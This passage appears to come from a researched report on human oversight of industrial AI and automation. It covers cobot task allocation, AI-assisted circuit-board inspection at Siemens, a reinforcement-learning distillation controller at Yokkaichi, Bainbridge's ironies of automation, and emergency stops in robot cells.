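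The evidence best supports a combination of the second and fourth explanations. People tend to let the robot assign tasks when assigning them is laborious and the robot's plan clearly saves time, and to keep the choice themselves when choosing is easy and has little downside. None of the experiments varied time pressure and ease of choice separately, so this explanation rests on comparing experiments that also differ in many other ways. A better test would give the same workers an easy screen and a difficult one, each with and without a production target. Schmidbauer and colleagues propose testing the effect of time pressure next.

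### A default that workers can change

The most promising arrangement for designers is to have the software do the tedious planning and propose a default division of tasks, which the worker may change when she has a reason. Some of the Lego participants asked for this, and the 87 people in the 2022 laboratory experiment liked being able to revise a proposal. The arrangement also fits complementary design, because the software can calculate a good plan and the worker knows what is different that day.

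Tausch, Kluge and Adolph (2020), in *Psychological Effects of the Allocation Process in Human–Robot Interaction*, describe how tasks could be allocated during production. Their model covers the criteria for the decision, the worker's influence on it and how the system communicates the result. In their example, a worker and a cobot build switchgear. The worker picks a task and the cobot starts the next one needed. After finishing, the cobot waits a while for an instruction, then chooses a task itself. It announces its choice aloud, and a tablet shows how it rates the available tasks. The worker can take over a task if the cobot does it badly, or hand one over when her hands are tired.

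The waiting period makes this practical because the worker can assign a task, but production continues if she is busy. In the pump cell, the cobot could lift the housings by default, and the worker could press one button to take that task back. The Tele Haase results suggest leaving checks with people by default, as long as each worker can hand over the ones she dislikes.

Designers also have to decide whether the system may overrule the worker. Noormohammadi-Asl and colleagues built a robot that estimates whether a person wants to lead or follow and adapts accordingly, but takes the lead back if the person performs badly. They tested it with 48 people. In a factory, such a rule could take control from a worker at the wrong moment, for instance when she has slowed down because the castings are faulty. It would be safer for the robot to propose a new plan and ask whether she agrees.

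A firm should set the default with its workers and review it regularly. Only one person in the adaptable gearbox group kept the starting speed throughout. If most workers in a plant keep making the same change, the default probably needs correcting.

None of these experiments followed people through months of production, so it is unclear whether workers would keep using their right to change the plan once the novelty wore off, or once a supervisor could see how many seconds it added. The experiments also provide no evidence on whether assigning tasks preserves skills, prevents strain injuries or causes quarrels between shifts that want different plans. Both Gombolay and colleagues and Schmidbauer and colleagues called for longer studies. A plant with several similar cells could run such a study by letting workers change the default plan in half of them for six months, then comparing output,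 defects, injuries and how many people asked to leave in the two halves.

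## Quality inspection with AI advice at a Siemens factory

Employees at Tele Haase most often kept checking tasks for themselves. Checking is also a common use of industrial AI, and overriding the AI is very simple. The software classifies a part as good or defective, and the inspector accepts or reverses that classification. Somebody can usually find out later whether the part was defective, so researchers can measure whether the inspector's intervention improved the result. EU law does not normally class inspection cameras that use AI as high-risk, so the firm largely decides for itself whether anyone reviews their output.

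### Two hundred circuit boards

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, in the summer of 2021. The researchers preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypotheses and rules for excluding participants in advance.

The 56 participants were the entire available workforce of one shift, and all had experience in quality control. Each looked at pictures of 200 printed circuit boards and approved or rejected each one. Twenty-eight boards were defective, with missing, wrong or faulty components. Participants had 35 minutes, or about ten seconds a board. The researchers excluded six people who ran out of time, one who approved everything and one whose results were far below the rest of the group's. The other 48 made 9,600 judgements.

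Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). They knew that a score below 90 meant a likely defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how often it was. For 22 of the 48, the score was the only advice. The other 26 also saw a heatmap, a coloured layer over the picture of the board being inspected that marks where the defect might be.

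In the supplement to their preprint, Senoner and colleagues explain how they made the score and the heatmap. They gave the software 200 other pictures, all of faultless boards. The software measures how closely a new picture resembles these and converts the result into the score. For the heatmap, it compares them point by point and colours each point blue if it matches a faultless board, or yellow to red if it differs. The software needs no examples of defects, so it can flag a kind of defect that nobody has seen before, but it can also flag a speck of dust.

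The heatmap group therefore had the same AI as the score-only group, but the heatmap let them check its advice by comparing the red patch with the same spot on the faultless board.

### What the workers added

An inspector who approved everything would be right about 172 of the 200 boards, or 86 per cent, without finding any defects. Senoner and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the percentage of faultless boards approved and the percentage of defective boards rejected. The inspector who approves everything gets (100 + 0) / 2, or 50 per cent, the same as someone tossing a coin. The AI by itself approved 169 of the 172 faultless boards and rejected 26 of the 28 defective ones, so its balanced accuracy was (98.3 + 92.9) / 2, or 95.6 per cent.

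The workers' board counts below are averages that follow from the published percentages.

| | AI alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards missed, of 28 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Faultless boards rejected, of 172 | 3 | 8 | Under 1 |
| Wrong AI judgements overruled | | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Correct AI judgements overruled | | 6.5% | 1.4% |

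When workers saw only the AI's score, their review made the result on these boards seven points worse than the AI alone. They corrected most of the AI's mistakes, but it had made only five, and they also reversed about 13 of its 195 correct judgements.

The heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points (95 per cent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0) and did not slow anyone down. But the heatmap group scored only 0.7 points higher than the AI alone, and that lead is uncertain because one more missed defect would have lowered the AI's score by 1.8 points.

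The gain also came entirely from rejecting fewer good boards. On average, the heatmap group rejected about two fewer than the AI did and missed just as many defects. At five seconds a board, an inspector would spend about 15 minutes keeping two good boards from being scrapped, which is worthwhile only if the boards are expensive.

These workers caught nearly every defect that the AI had missed, but this brought no net gain because they also approved, on average, almost two defective boards that the AI had correctly flagged. In the score-only group, the AI had flagged more than four of the five defective boards that workers approved.

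The score-only group's main problem was rejecting too much good advice, the opposite of the automation bias that discussions of oversight usually focus on. Both groups had the same authority to overrule the AI. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they had equal causal power, but the heatmap improved epistemic access for the group that saw it. A firm that gives inspectors the final say but shows them only a score may therefore ship more defects than if it let the AI decide alone.

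### Why the heatmap did not help radiologists intervene

In 2024 Senoner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. They also repeated the circuit-board task in 2021 with people recruited online who had no special training. Each cell shows two figures, the first for the score alone and the second for the score with a heatmap.

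| | Factory workers | Lay people, same boards | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI judgements overruled | 86.4% → 96.9% | 65.8% → 79.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |
| Correct AI judgements overruled | 6.5% → 1.4% | 7.1% → 4.8% | 27.6% → 17.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% → 96.3% | 81.4% → 87.6% | 79.1% → 83.8% |
| Balanced accuracy of the AI alone | 95.6% | 95.6% | 82.2% |

The heatmap improved the radiologists' balanced accuracy only because they agreed with the AI more often when it was right. They also agreed with it more often when it was wrong, though this difference could be due to chance, since the AI made only five mistakes and the paper reports no statistical test of it. Still, there is no sign that the heatmap helped radiologists catch the AI's errors, and they found 90.4 per cent of the lesions with or without it.

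Lack of expertise is an unlikely explanation. The radiologists averaged more than 13 years' experience, about as much as the factory workers, and the heatmap also helped lay people with no experience overrule wrong judgements. The cause probably lies in the pictures and the heatmaps.

All faultless boards of one type look the same, so a worker can compare a suspicious spot with the reference picture. Healthy chests differ, so no reference picture can show what a particular patient's lung should look like. The heatmaps also had different meanings. On a board, red marks a visible departure from a good product, while the X-ray heatmap, made with a method called GradCAM, marks the areas that most influenced the network's output. A radiologist can see which shadow influenced the output, but still has to decide whether it is a lesion.

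The X-ray AI was also less reliable, with five mistakes in 50 pictures instead of five in 200. Senoner and colleagues add that radiologists judge cautiously because a missed lesion is worse than a false alarm. The experiments cannot separate these causes. For a factory, they suggest that a heatmap is most useful where an inspector can compare the part with a clear standard, such as for a circuit board or a machined edge, and less useful for a natural material such as leather or wood.

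The medical literature is similarly divided. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that explanations had both positive and negative effects. It also found favourable results in 76 of 87 studies that compared people working alone with people using AI, but that comparison does not show whether people using AI did better than the AI alone. The lay people judging circuit boards reached a balanced accuracy of 72.4 per cent without AI and 87.6 per cent with the score and heatmap, but the AI alone reached 95.6 per cent. Senoner and colleagues had no group of Siemens workers without AI, so the experiment does not show how well those workers inspect boards unaided.

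### Highlights in the wrong place

A heatmap can also cause automation bias. In two experiments that simulated quality control in a chocolate factory, participants decided whether moulds contained faulty bars. They always saw the AI's verdict, and half the time they also saw highlights on the areas that led to it. The highlights made people faster, and helped when they marked the actual fault. When a highlight marked an intact area and the fault was elsewhere, people made more errors. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould, so they looked at the real fault less often. Individuals differed widely, so a plant should not assume that one inspector's good performance is typical of the shift.

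Misplaced highlights could also explain why the Siemens workers approved some of the defects that the AI had flagged. If the red patch lies on a sound component, an inspector who checks only that spot will conclude that the AI raised a false alarm.

The risk may be greater where there is no clear line between good and bad. Müller and Knoll's *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?* investigated whether highlights can shift the standard people apply, again using pictures of faulty chocolate bars. If highlighting makes a small scratch on a car door look worse, for example, inspectors could start rejecting doors that the plant used to accept, even though nobody had decided to change the standard.

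### From an experiment to a working line

The Siemens experiment used real products and experienced workers, which makes it more convincing than most research of this kind. But it covered one shift at one factory, in a single session of at most 35 minutes. That was too short for workers to become bored or to learn which of the AI's alarms to ignore, as they might over several weeks. The workers judged still images, whereas an inspector holding the board can tilt it to the light. The experiment also included only visible defects, not faults such as a chip that looks perfect but fails an electrical test.

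Defects were also unusually common, at 14 per cent of the boards. Senoner and colleagues argue that this probably made little difference because both groups saw the same pictures. That argument supports the comparison between the score and the heatmap, but not the comparison with the AI alone, because people tend to miss more defects when defects are rare, while software applies the same threshold to every board. On a line with one bad board in a thousand, the heatmap group's small lead over the AI could easily disappear.

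Siemens funded one of the researchers but had no control over the study. Two of the researchers now work at EthonAI, which sells AI software to manufacturers. Preregistration limits how far these interests could have influenced the results, but an independent replication at another plant would be valuable.

### Keeping inspectors motivated and skilled

The Siemens workers had an average of 13.8 years' experience, so most had learned to inspect boards long before they had AI advice. New inspectors may learn the job with AI already in place. *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* tested how this affects them, using a snowshoe inspection task at a training factory in Aix-en-Provence.

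In *Practice With Less AI Makes Perfect* (2024), 102 students played the last worker on an assembly line. They checked 30 nearly finished snowshoes, six of which had an assembly error, and completed the good ones. One group trained without AI. In another, the AI decided whether each snowshoe had an error, and it was always right. In the third, the AI only suggested an answer and the student decided. This AI missed one of the six errors, and the students knew it was 83 per cent reliable. Everyone then checked another 30 snowshoes without AI, as if it had failed.

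Students whose AI made the decisions felt less autonomy, were less motivated and engaged during training, and acquired less skill. Those who made the final decision themselves coped better once the AI was gone. This is a good reason to let trainees decide, but the deciding AI was also perfect, while the advising AI made mistakes that the students knew about. Knowing that they might find an error the AI had missed could have kept them looking, regardless of who had the final say. Adding a group with an advising AI that was always right would help separate the two explanations.

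*Human-centered AI for industry 5.0 (HUMAI5.0)* (Passalacqua, Cabour and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier pilot that compared similar systems while the AI was still running. Both the version that decided and the version that advised made people faster and more accurate than manual checking, and the advising version led to the most autonomy and motivation. The chapter recommends the advising version for long-term use. The pilot is far too small to support that recommendation, with only nine engineering students divided among three conditions, although the larger experiment points the same way.

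Training is the cheapest application for a plant. New inspectors could first check parts without advice, then with advice that contains known mistakes, and get the correct answer after each part. Practising with misplaced highlights would also teach them to search the whole board.

### Measuring whether overrides help

To find out whether its inspectors improve on the AI, a plant has to record the AI's judgement, the inspector's decision and the true condition of each part. An electrical test can often establish the true condition. Otherwise, a second inspector can examine the part without seeing the AI's judgement or the first inspector's decision. The plant should check every part on which the inspector and the AI disagreed, plus a random sample of those on which they agreed, because both may have missed the same defect.

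Three percentages then decide the matter. Let *e* be the share of parts on which the AI is wrong, *p* the share of its wrong judgements that inspectors overrule, and *q* the share of its correct judgements that they overrule. Human review reduces the total number of mistakes if

*e* × *p* > (1 − *e*) × *q*

At Siemens, *e* was 2.5 per cent. With the score alone, the workers corrected mistakes on about 2.2 per cent of all boards and introduced new ones on 6.3 per cent. With the heatmap, they corrected mistakes on 2.4 per cent of boards and introduced new ones on 1.4 per cent.

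The formula also gives the AI error rate below which review stops helping. If the heatmap group kept overruling at the same rates, they would add more mistakes than they removed once the AI was wrong on fewer than about 1.4 per cent of boards. For the score-only group, the threshold is 7 per cent. A plant that installs a better model should therefore measure again whether review helps, because inspectors who improved results with the old model may now make them worse.

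Aharari, who proposes a framework for explainable inspection AI, points out that operators must decide quickly even though some mistakes are more serious than others. An inspector who stops one defective brake controller but wrongly rejects ten good ones adds to the number of mistakes but may prevent an accident. The plant should count missed defects and wrongly rejected parts separately, and weight each by its severity before adding them up.

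A good AI makes so few mistakes that a plant could wait months for enough of them to test whether inspectors catch them. As at the press cell, the plant can introduce errors deliberately. Here, it can attach a wrong score or a misplaced highlight to a part whose condition it knows, then remove that part before shipping. To detect automation bias, it can have inspectors record their own judgement on some parts before they see the AI's, then count how often they change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice. Both tests should include the last hour of a night shift.

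Asking inspectors how much they trust the AI cannot replace measuring how often they wrongly overrule it. At Siemens, the two groups reported almost the same trust, 4.9 and 5.0 out of 7, although the score-only group overruled the AI's correct judgements nearly five times as often.

If the overrides do not help, the plant can improve what inspectors see or change which parts they review. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants oversaw an AI that graded student tests. They often checked every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating, and preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and the AI's known weaknesses. In the circuit-board task, this could mean reviewing only boards with scores between 80 and 95, plus a random sample of the rest to look for errors the AI makes with high confidence. Inspectors would then also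 have more than five seconds for each board they review.

A manager might instead remove human review from a product altogether. Human-in-command allows this, but the decision should be based on measurements from that product and that line. The plant should also keep testing a sample by hand to catch any drop in the AI's reliability caused by a new supplier's components or a dirty lens.

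## Supervising an AI controller in a chemical plant

When software adjusts valves day and night, operators cannot accept or reverse each decision separately, as an inspector at Siemens could, because each setting takes effect before anyone has looked at it. They have to watch the process and take over if it goes wrong. Operators at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, first supervised an AI this way in January 2022, when a controller from the automation company Yokogawa began a 35-day run on a distillation column. The plant then belonged to JSR. That April it became part of a new company, ENEOS Materials, which formally adopted the controller in 2023.

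### The column and its two valves

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It is a tall vessel in which a liquid mixture boils at the bottom and the vapour rises through a stack of trays. The substance with the lower boiling point collects towards the top. Separation is hard when the boiling points are close. Butadiene boils at about −4 °C, and 1-butene, which often accompanies it, boils at about −6 °C.

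Operators have to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level, because fluctuations can spoil the product. They also want to heat the column with as little steam as possible, relying mainly on waste heat from other processes, which is cheap but varies. These aims interfere with each other, since extra heat boils off more liquid and lowers the level. A sudden shower cools the column and disrupts both. In Yokogawa's customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, members of the production team recall adjusting two valves by hand and intervening often.

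The plant had already tried ordinary automation. The standard method, PID control, compares a measurement with its target and moves a valve according to the size of the gap, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. One PID controller can hold one level well, but where two valves each affect both the level and the heat, each controller's corrections disturb what the other is controlling. Advanced process control (APC) coordinates several controllers using a mathematical model of the plant. Yokogawa (2022) explained when it announced the test that APC works poorly with rapid vaporisation and large changes in raw materials.

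### Training and approval

Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the controller's algorithm, FKDPP, in 2018. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a score for the results and increasingly chooses the actions that score well. Trial and error on a real column would be dangerous, so engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the software there. Kenji Hasegawa, a Yokogawa vice-president, says in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the software needed only about 30 trials.

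Two features help keep the number of trials low. The algorithm can evaluate valves separately instead of in every combination. Six valves with ten settings each have a million combinations but only 60 individual settings. The algorithm also changes its strategy only slightly at each update, so one misleading result cannot undo everything it has learned.

Somebody has to write the scoring formula that determines what the controller aims for. Suppose the formula deducts one point for each percentage point the level is off target and two points for each extra tonne of steam. The software will then let the level drift by almost two percentage points to save a tonne of steam. Takamitsu Matsubara, who helped develop FKDPP, called the design of this formula the key to reinforcement learning. A plant manager who approves a controller without understanding its formula leaves the supplier to decide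 the trade-off between level accuracy and steam use.

The companies worked on the project from August 2020 and gave the software power over the valves in stages:

1. Engineers ran the trained model on past plant data. They checked whether its settings were stable and how it handled situations in which problems had occurred.
2. The model received live data and recommended settings. Operators decided whether to use them and entered them by hand.
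3. Once experienced operators were satisfied with the recommendations, the companies connected the model to the plant's control system and let it set the valves directly.

Past data are a weak test because they record how the column responded to the operators' settings, which may differ from the software's. The live trial was more informative, and it let the people who knew the column best reject a bad model before it controlled anything. But a trial like this can also make the software look better than it is, because if operators ignore a bad recommendation, nobody sees the harm it would have done. On the ten-level scale of automation, the final stage took the plant from level 4 to at least level 7.

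### Limits, interlocks and taking over

Several protections do not depend on the software being right. A March 2021 collection of practical examples, hosted by Japan's Fire and Disaster Management Agency, includes this project and specifies that the software's output must stay within the range the equipment can safely tolerate. Such a limit works even if the model has learned something absurd.

The controller also operates through the plant's existing control system, which has interlocks. An interlock blocks or stops an action when a set condition is not met, for example by cutting off the heat if the liquid level falls too low. Emergency shutdown and fire-protection systems provide further protection. The companies planned how staff would respond if the AI malfunctioned.

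Production staff said that the software sometimes moves the valves in ways no person would think of. Engineers therefore have to check that the old interlocks still cover every dangerous combination of valve positions, including those no operator would have chosen.

Interlocks prevent accidents, but they do not keep the butadiene pure. If the software performs badly, the team can stop it and return to what the team calls normal operation. For these two valves, that means manual control, because PID and APC had not worked. The fallback therefore depends on manual control skills that operators no longer need day to day.

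During the 35 days, operators nervous about the AI's unfamiliar valve movements phoned a member of the team several times to ask whether they could stop it. They were technically able to, but the calls suggest that they did not feel free to do so on their own authority. They also had a reason to hesitate, since stopping the AI on day 20, for example, could have spoiled the result. Hasegawa wrote that the project would count as a success only if the column ran for at least 30 days entirely under the AI's control. Asking a colleague is often sensible, but before such a test a plant should tell its operators that they may stop the AI first and explain later.

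### What the companies claim

Yokogawa and ENEOS Materials jointly announced the formal adoption after the field test had run for about a year (Yokogawa, 2023). The companies qualify several of the claims in their own publications.

| Claim | Qualification |
|---|---|
| Steam use and CO2 emissions fell by 40 per cent | The comparison is with the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level |
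| The AI eliminated substandard product | Hasegawa wrote that quality in the 35 days equalled average periods of normal operation |
| The same model still worked after maintenance | Yokogawa's customer story describes a modified model that started in April 2022, after a shutdown |
| Operators no longer had to intervene | They still had to monitor, and "basically" no intervention was required |

The first qualification could make a large difference. If maintaining the level took a tenth of the column's steam, a 40 per cent cut in that steam would save only 4 per cent of the total. The third may be explained by, for example, a second shutdown after which nobody had to change the model. Without such an explanation, the two accounts conflict.

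Almost all the evidence about results comes from companies that wanted the project to succeed. The government's collection of examples describes the design before the AI took direct control, so it cannot confirm how well the controller performed. Hiroshi Tanoguchi of Yokogawa said in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Digital Feature* (2023) that the company had verified the model with the help of government guidelines. These guidelines, *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021), help firms set reliability requirements and record how they met them. The Yokogawa manager who started the project and his main contact at JSR had both served on the committee that wrote them. That made the two men well qualified to apply the guidelines, but it also meant the verification was not an outside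 check.

The test was also too short to establish much about rare failures. If failures occur at random, 35 days without one gives 95 per cent confidence only that they happen less often than about once every 12 days. A full year without one would give the same confidence that they happen less than about three times a year. The controller has now been in use for much longer, so a log of every time operators switched it off, with their reasons, would be more useful than another efficiency figure.

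### Later deployments

In February 2023 Yokogawa began selling the same kind of AI for small controllers installed close to individual machines. Tanoguchi said that people without AI expertise could create a model for these controllers, and that the controllers could act every hundredth of a second. At that speed, people can control the AI only through its design, its limits and the power to stop it.

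Saudi Aramco uses several coordinated FKDPP programs to control the removal of acid gases from natural gas at its Fadhili gas plant. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a familiar sequence of simulator training, reliability checks and integration with the plant's existing safety functions. Aramco introduced the programs in three phases, each covering more of the process. According to Petroleum Australia's *Yokogawa implements AI agents at Aramco's Fahili Gas Plant*, initial results included 10 to 15 per cent cuts in the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the acid gases. The companies were still evaluating the system in detail when they announced it.

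Yokogawa then made AI a standard part of its main control system, CENTUM, with version R7.02, on sale from 19 November 2026 (*「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売*, 2026). This will make such tools easier to adopt, but the first project was cautious only partly because of the software. JSR and Yokogawa also spent 18 months on the project, met online every week and had operators try the recommendations by hand. A plant that buys the function with its next upgrade does not automatically get that preparation.

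### Bainbridge's argument

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why preparation matters in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper that drew largely on process plants. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate work partly because they consider people unreliable. They leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate.
2. The operators' main remaining jobs are to monitor the automation and to take over when it fails.
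3. Taking over is harder than routine control, because the process is already behaving abnormally and the operator has to diagnose the fault and act quickly.
4. Manual skill fades without use. Operators also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results, so those who only watch lose that knowledge or never acquire it.
5. They also lack an up-to-date picture of the process. In manually controlled plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.
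6. Monitoring does not fill the gap. People cannot watch a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour without their attention slipping, and good automation can hide a growing fault by compensating for it.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training. She also warned that the first generation of automated plants would be misleadingly safe, because their operators had learned to run the process by hand.

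Yokkaichi fits this description closely. The team that approved the AI had years of practice with the two valves and could tell when a recommendation was odd. Someone who joined after 2022 may never have controlled the column through a rainstorm. If the AI fails in one, that person will have to do a job that even the experienced team found difficult. The plant may be able to return to an earlier AI model, but this helps only if the fault is in the new model and not in a sensor that both models use.

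### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested part of this argument in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked automation by degree, which is higher when the machine takes over later stages of the work or does more within a stage.

With more automation, people generally performed better and had a lighter workload while the machine functioned. When it failed, they performed worse and were less aware of the situation. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because the higher the tree, the harder it falls. These losses were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Software that recommends valve settings already selects actions, even if an operator still enters the settings. Keeping an AI in an advisory role may therefore protect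 operators' awareness less than plant managers expect.

Many experiments of this kind use simplified tasks and participants with little training. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for the same trade-off among licensed nuclear operators in a realistic control-room simulator and reported that it did not appear. They argued that designers should not assume laboratory results apply to complex plants, where trained crews work with many systems at once.

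Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. They argued that Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen an unsuitable kind of automation and had not measured routine performance, which is half of the trade-off. They added that the operators' own ratings partly supported the lumberjack effect, and that the study may have been too small to detect it. These objections are serious, but they leave open whether the effect occurs in real control rooms.

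Training could explain why the two sets of results differ. Nuclear operators regularly rehearse failures in simulators, as Bainbridge recommended, so they may keep skills that other people lose. A chemical plant that automates a column without adding rehearsal cannot count on the same result. Short experiments also mostly test whether people lose track of the current situation. They provide little evidence of how well someone controls a valve after two years without touching it, so a plant has to measure its own operators' loss of skill.

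### What operators experience

The Yokkaichi team reports that operators have become comfortable with the AI and learn new techniques by watching it. This is a fair point against Bainbridge, because software that finds better ways to run a column could teach people techniques they would never have discovered. But operators who notice a clever valve movement may not be able to repeat it, especially as the team believes that a person cannot operate both valves at once. The interviews also appeared in the supplier's publicity, which would be unlikely to feature a dissatisfied operator.

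Vegter, Blok and Wesselink (2025) give a less positive account in *Process industry disrupted*. They followed the development of a data-analysis tool at a chemical plant and the use of another at a pharmaceutical plant. Both tools advised people and did not control equipment. Four of the six companies they had lined up declined to take part, so the two that agreed may be unusually open.

At the chemical plant, the tool's developer wanted people in different roles to discuss it. Managers and a senior technologist attended the online meeting, but no operators did. Staff said operators had little access to video calls, yet an operator later gave the researchers a video tour of the site on a tablet. The plant manager also wanted to keep the tool from operators because he considered it unfinished and thought people responsible for safety were right to distrust technology whose workings they could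 not see. His concerns are a good reason not to make operators rely on an early version, but they don't justify leaving operators out of the discussion, because operators know which warnings would be useful.

One engineer there estimated that only four or five of a shift's 30 operators really understood the process. Another wanted panel operators to let the plant run itself and intervene only when something stopped or behaved abnormally. Bainbridge had warned about this division of work almost four decades earlier. If the first engineer is right about the operators' knowledge, taking away their remaining practice will make the problem worse.

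The manager also expected fewer people on each shift. Nobody was losing their job, but he was hiring fewer staff, and he mentioned a fear of being responsible for the whole plant with only three workers. A firm that counts reduced staffing as a benefit of AI should check how many people it needs when the AI fails. It could need more than before if those people are out of practice.

A senior operator at the pharmaceutical plant at first found the new tool very useful. It once emailed him that the acidity in a tank was changing before his regular display showed it, and he fixed the problem early. But the tool needed a second screen that he could not watch for eight hours, and some alarms came without an explanation. He logged in less and less, and his colleagues stopped altogether. The plant still formally had an extra layer of monitoring, but only one person was using it. Its specialists now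 ask operators which problems are hard to spot before offering them a model.

More recent interviews suggest that companies elsewhere are also unsure how much authority to give AI. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields including energy, cars and defence. They propose that an AI with too much authority for a firm's checks, technical limits and staff skills is dangerous, while one with too little causes pointless friction. This idea is plausible but untested. The interviewees were also mostly software architects and managers, who may not know how a night shift responds to an alarm.

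### Language-model agents in plant systems

Yokogawa calls its controllers at Fadhili "agents", but they differ greatly from agents built on language models. A valve controller produces a few numbers, and engineers can limit each one. A language-model agent carries out a task in many steps that it chooses itself. If asked to find out why a column uses too much steam, it might read the alarm log, search maintenance records, write new control code and send it to the plant. Its possible actions depend on which systems it can reach, and nobody can list all the possible sequences of actions beforehand.

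In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies in the United States, Australia and several partner countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment. Under the document's four principles, operators should understand AI's particular risks, consider whether AI is justified for the task, establish governance and testing, and build in oversight and ways to fail safely.

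The second principle covers whether to use AI at all, a part of human-in-command that the EU's AI Act mostly leaves out. A plant should ask whether established technology would do the job before it takes on the extra risk of AI. The agencies also advise that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions in operational technology, and they warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The guidance is voluntary, and it calls for a person in the loop on important decisions without solving the practical problem of getting those decisions reviewed properly.

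Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that step-by-step approval does not work well for agents, because they produce plans, explanations and actions faster than people can review them. Users who must approve one request after another develop "approval fatigue". They stop reading closely and start to take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. With extended use, they also lose the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

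Suppose an agent in a control room asks for approval every 20 seconds, and approving one request in 500 would cause harm. An operator would have to review 1,440 requests in an eight-hour shift, about three of them harmful, while also running the plant. If the agent asked less often, the operator could review each request more easily, but each approval would cover more actions.

The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws mainly on research into coding assistants, chatbots and older automation, and it includes no experiment in a plant. Process control offers better conditions for oversight in some ways, because many chemical processes change over minutes and a simulator can often show what a new setting would do. But mistakes can be harder to undo, since a ruptured vessel cannot be restored the way a deleted file usually can.

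### Limits, practice and staged authority

A plant can replace most individual approvals with limits that its own staff set beforehand. For a valve controller, these would cover how far and how fast each valve may move. The plant could give a language-model agent broad read access but very little write access. A simple, separate program would reject any setting outside the permitted range, and the agent would have no access to the interlocks. Operators would then review complete proposals a few times a shift, each with the simulator's prediction of its effects.

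Limits should also give people time to take over. The Yokkaichi controller keeps the level within 5 per cent of its target. If the level drifted by half a percentage point a minute, an alarm at 3 per cent would give the operator four minutes before the level left that band, while an alarm at 4.5 per cent would give one minute. In the Japanese collection of examples, a system by ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks has to indicate when the plant is operating outside the conditions covered by the system's training. The published requirements for Yokogawa's controller do not include this warning, though it would show operators when to pay close attention.

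Manual practice need not reduce the steam saving much. If operators ran the column by hand for one shift in 20, the saving would fall from 40 to 38 per cent. With three shifts a day and four crews, each crew would get about one manual shift a month. Practice on the real column in calm weather would not prepare them for a storm or a broken sensor, but they could train for those on the simulator that trained the AI. The plant could record how long each crew takes to stabilise the level after a simulated failure, and schedule more practice if the times get longer. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend preserving skills, rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue.

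Authority can grow in stages, as it did at Yokkaichi, provided that it can also shrink. A plant might use rules like these:

| Stage | What the AI may do | Before it moves up |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommend settings, which operators enter | Operators explain every rejected recommendation and engineers resolve the causes |
| Daytime control | Set the valves within narrow limits while an engineer is on site | Every crew passes a takeover drill |
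| Continuous control | Set the valves day and night within the full safe range | No higher stage; the plant reviews the AI's authority every year |

When the plant introduces new raw materials, replaces a sensor or modifies the model, it should return the AI to an earlier stage until staff have tested it again. Any crew should also be able to move the AI back immediately, without making a phone call. Every shift should have enough trained people to run the column by hand until the engineers have found the fault.

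## Emergency stops, line-stop cords and deaths in robot cells

A well-placed alarm could give an operator at Yokkaichi four minutes to take over the column, but someone standing next to a robot arm may have less than a second before it hits them. Machine builders therefore have people trigger some stops and sensors trigger others, and they rely on padlocks to keep a machine still while somebody works on it.

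### Buttons, gates and padlocks

ISO 10218-2, the international standard for robot cells, has separate clauses for normal, emergency and protective stops (ISO, 2025). Lockout is a further measure for people who have to work inside the machine.

| Measure | Who or what acts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Normal stop | The operator or the program | At the end of a job or shift |
| Emergency stop | A person who presses a red button | When somebody notices a danger |
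| Protective stop | A sensor, or a switch on the gate | When someone comes too close to a moving robot |
| Lockout | The worker, with a personal padlock | During repairs, cleaning and clearing jams |

Most industrial robots work behind a fence, and opening the gate triggers a protective stop. Where people pass parts in and out, a light curtain (a row of light beams) can replace part of the fence. Releasing an emergency-stop button must not restart the machine. Somebody has to do that separately, after checking that nobody is inside.

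On a line with several robots, designers also have to decide which machines each button and gate will stop. Stopping the whole line is safer, but then the plant loses production whenever one robot drops a part.

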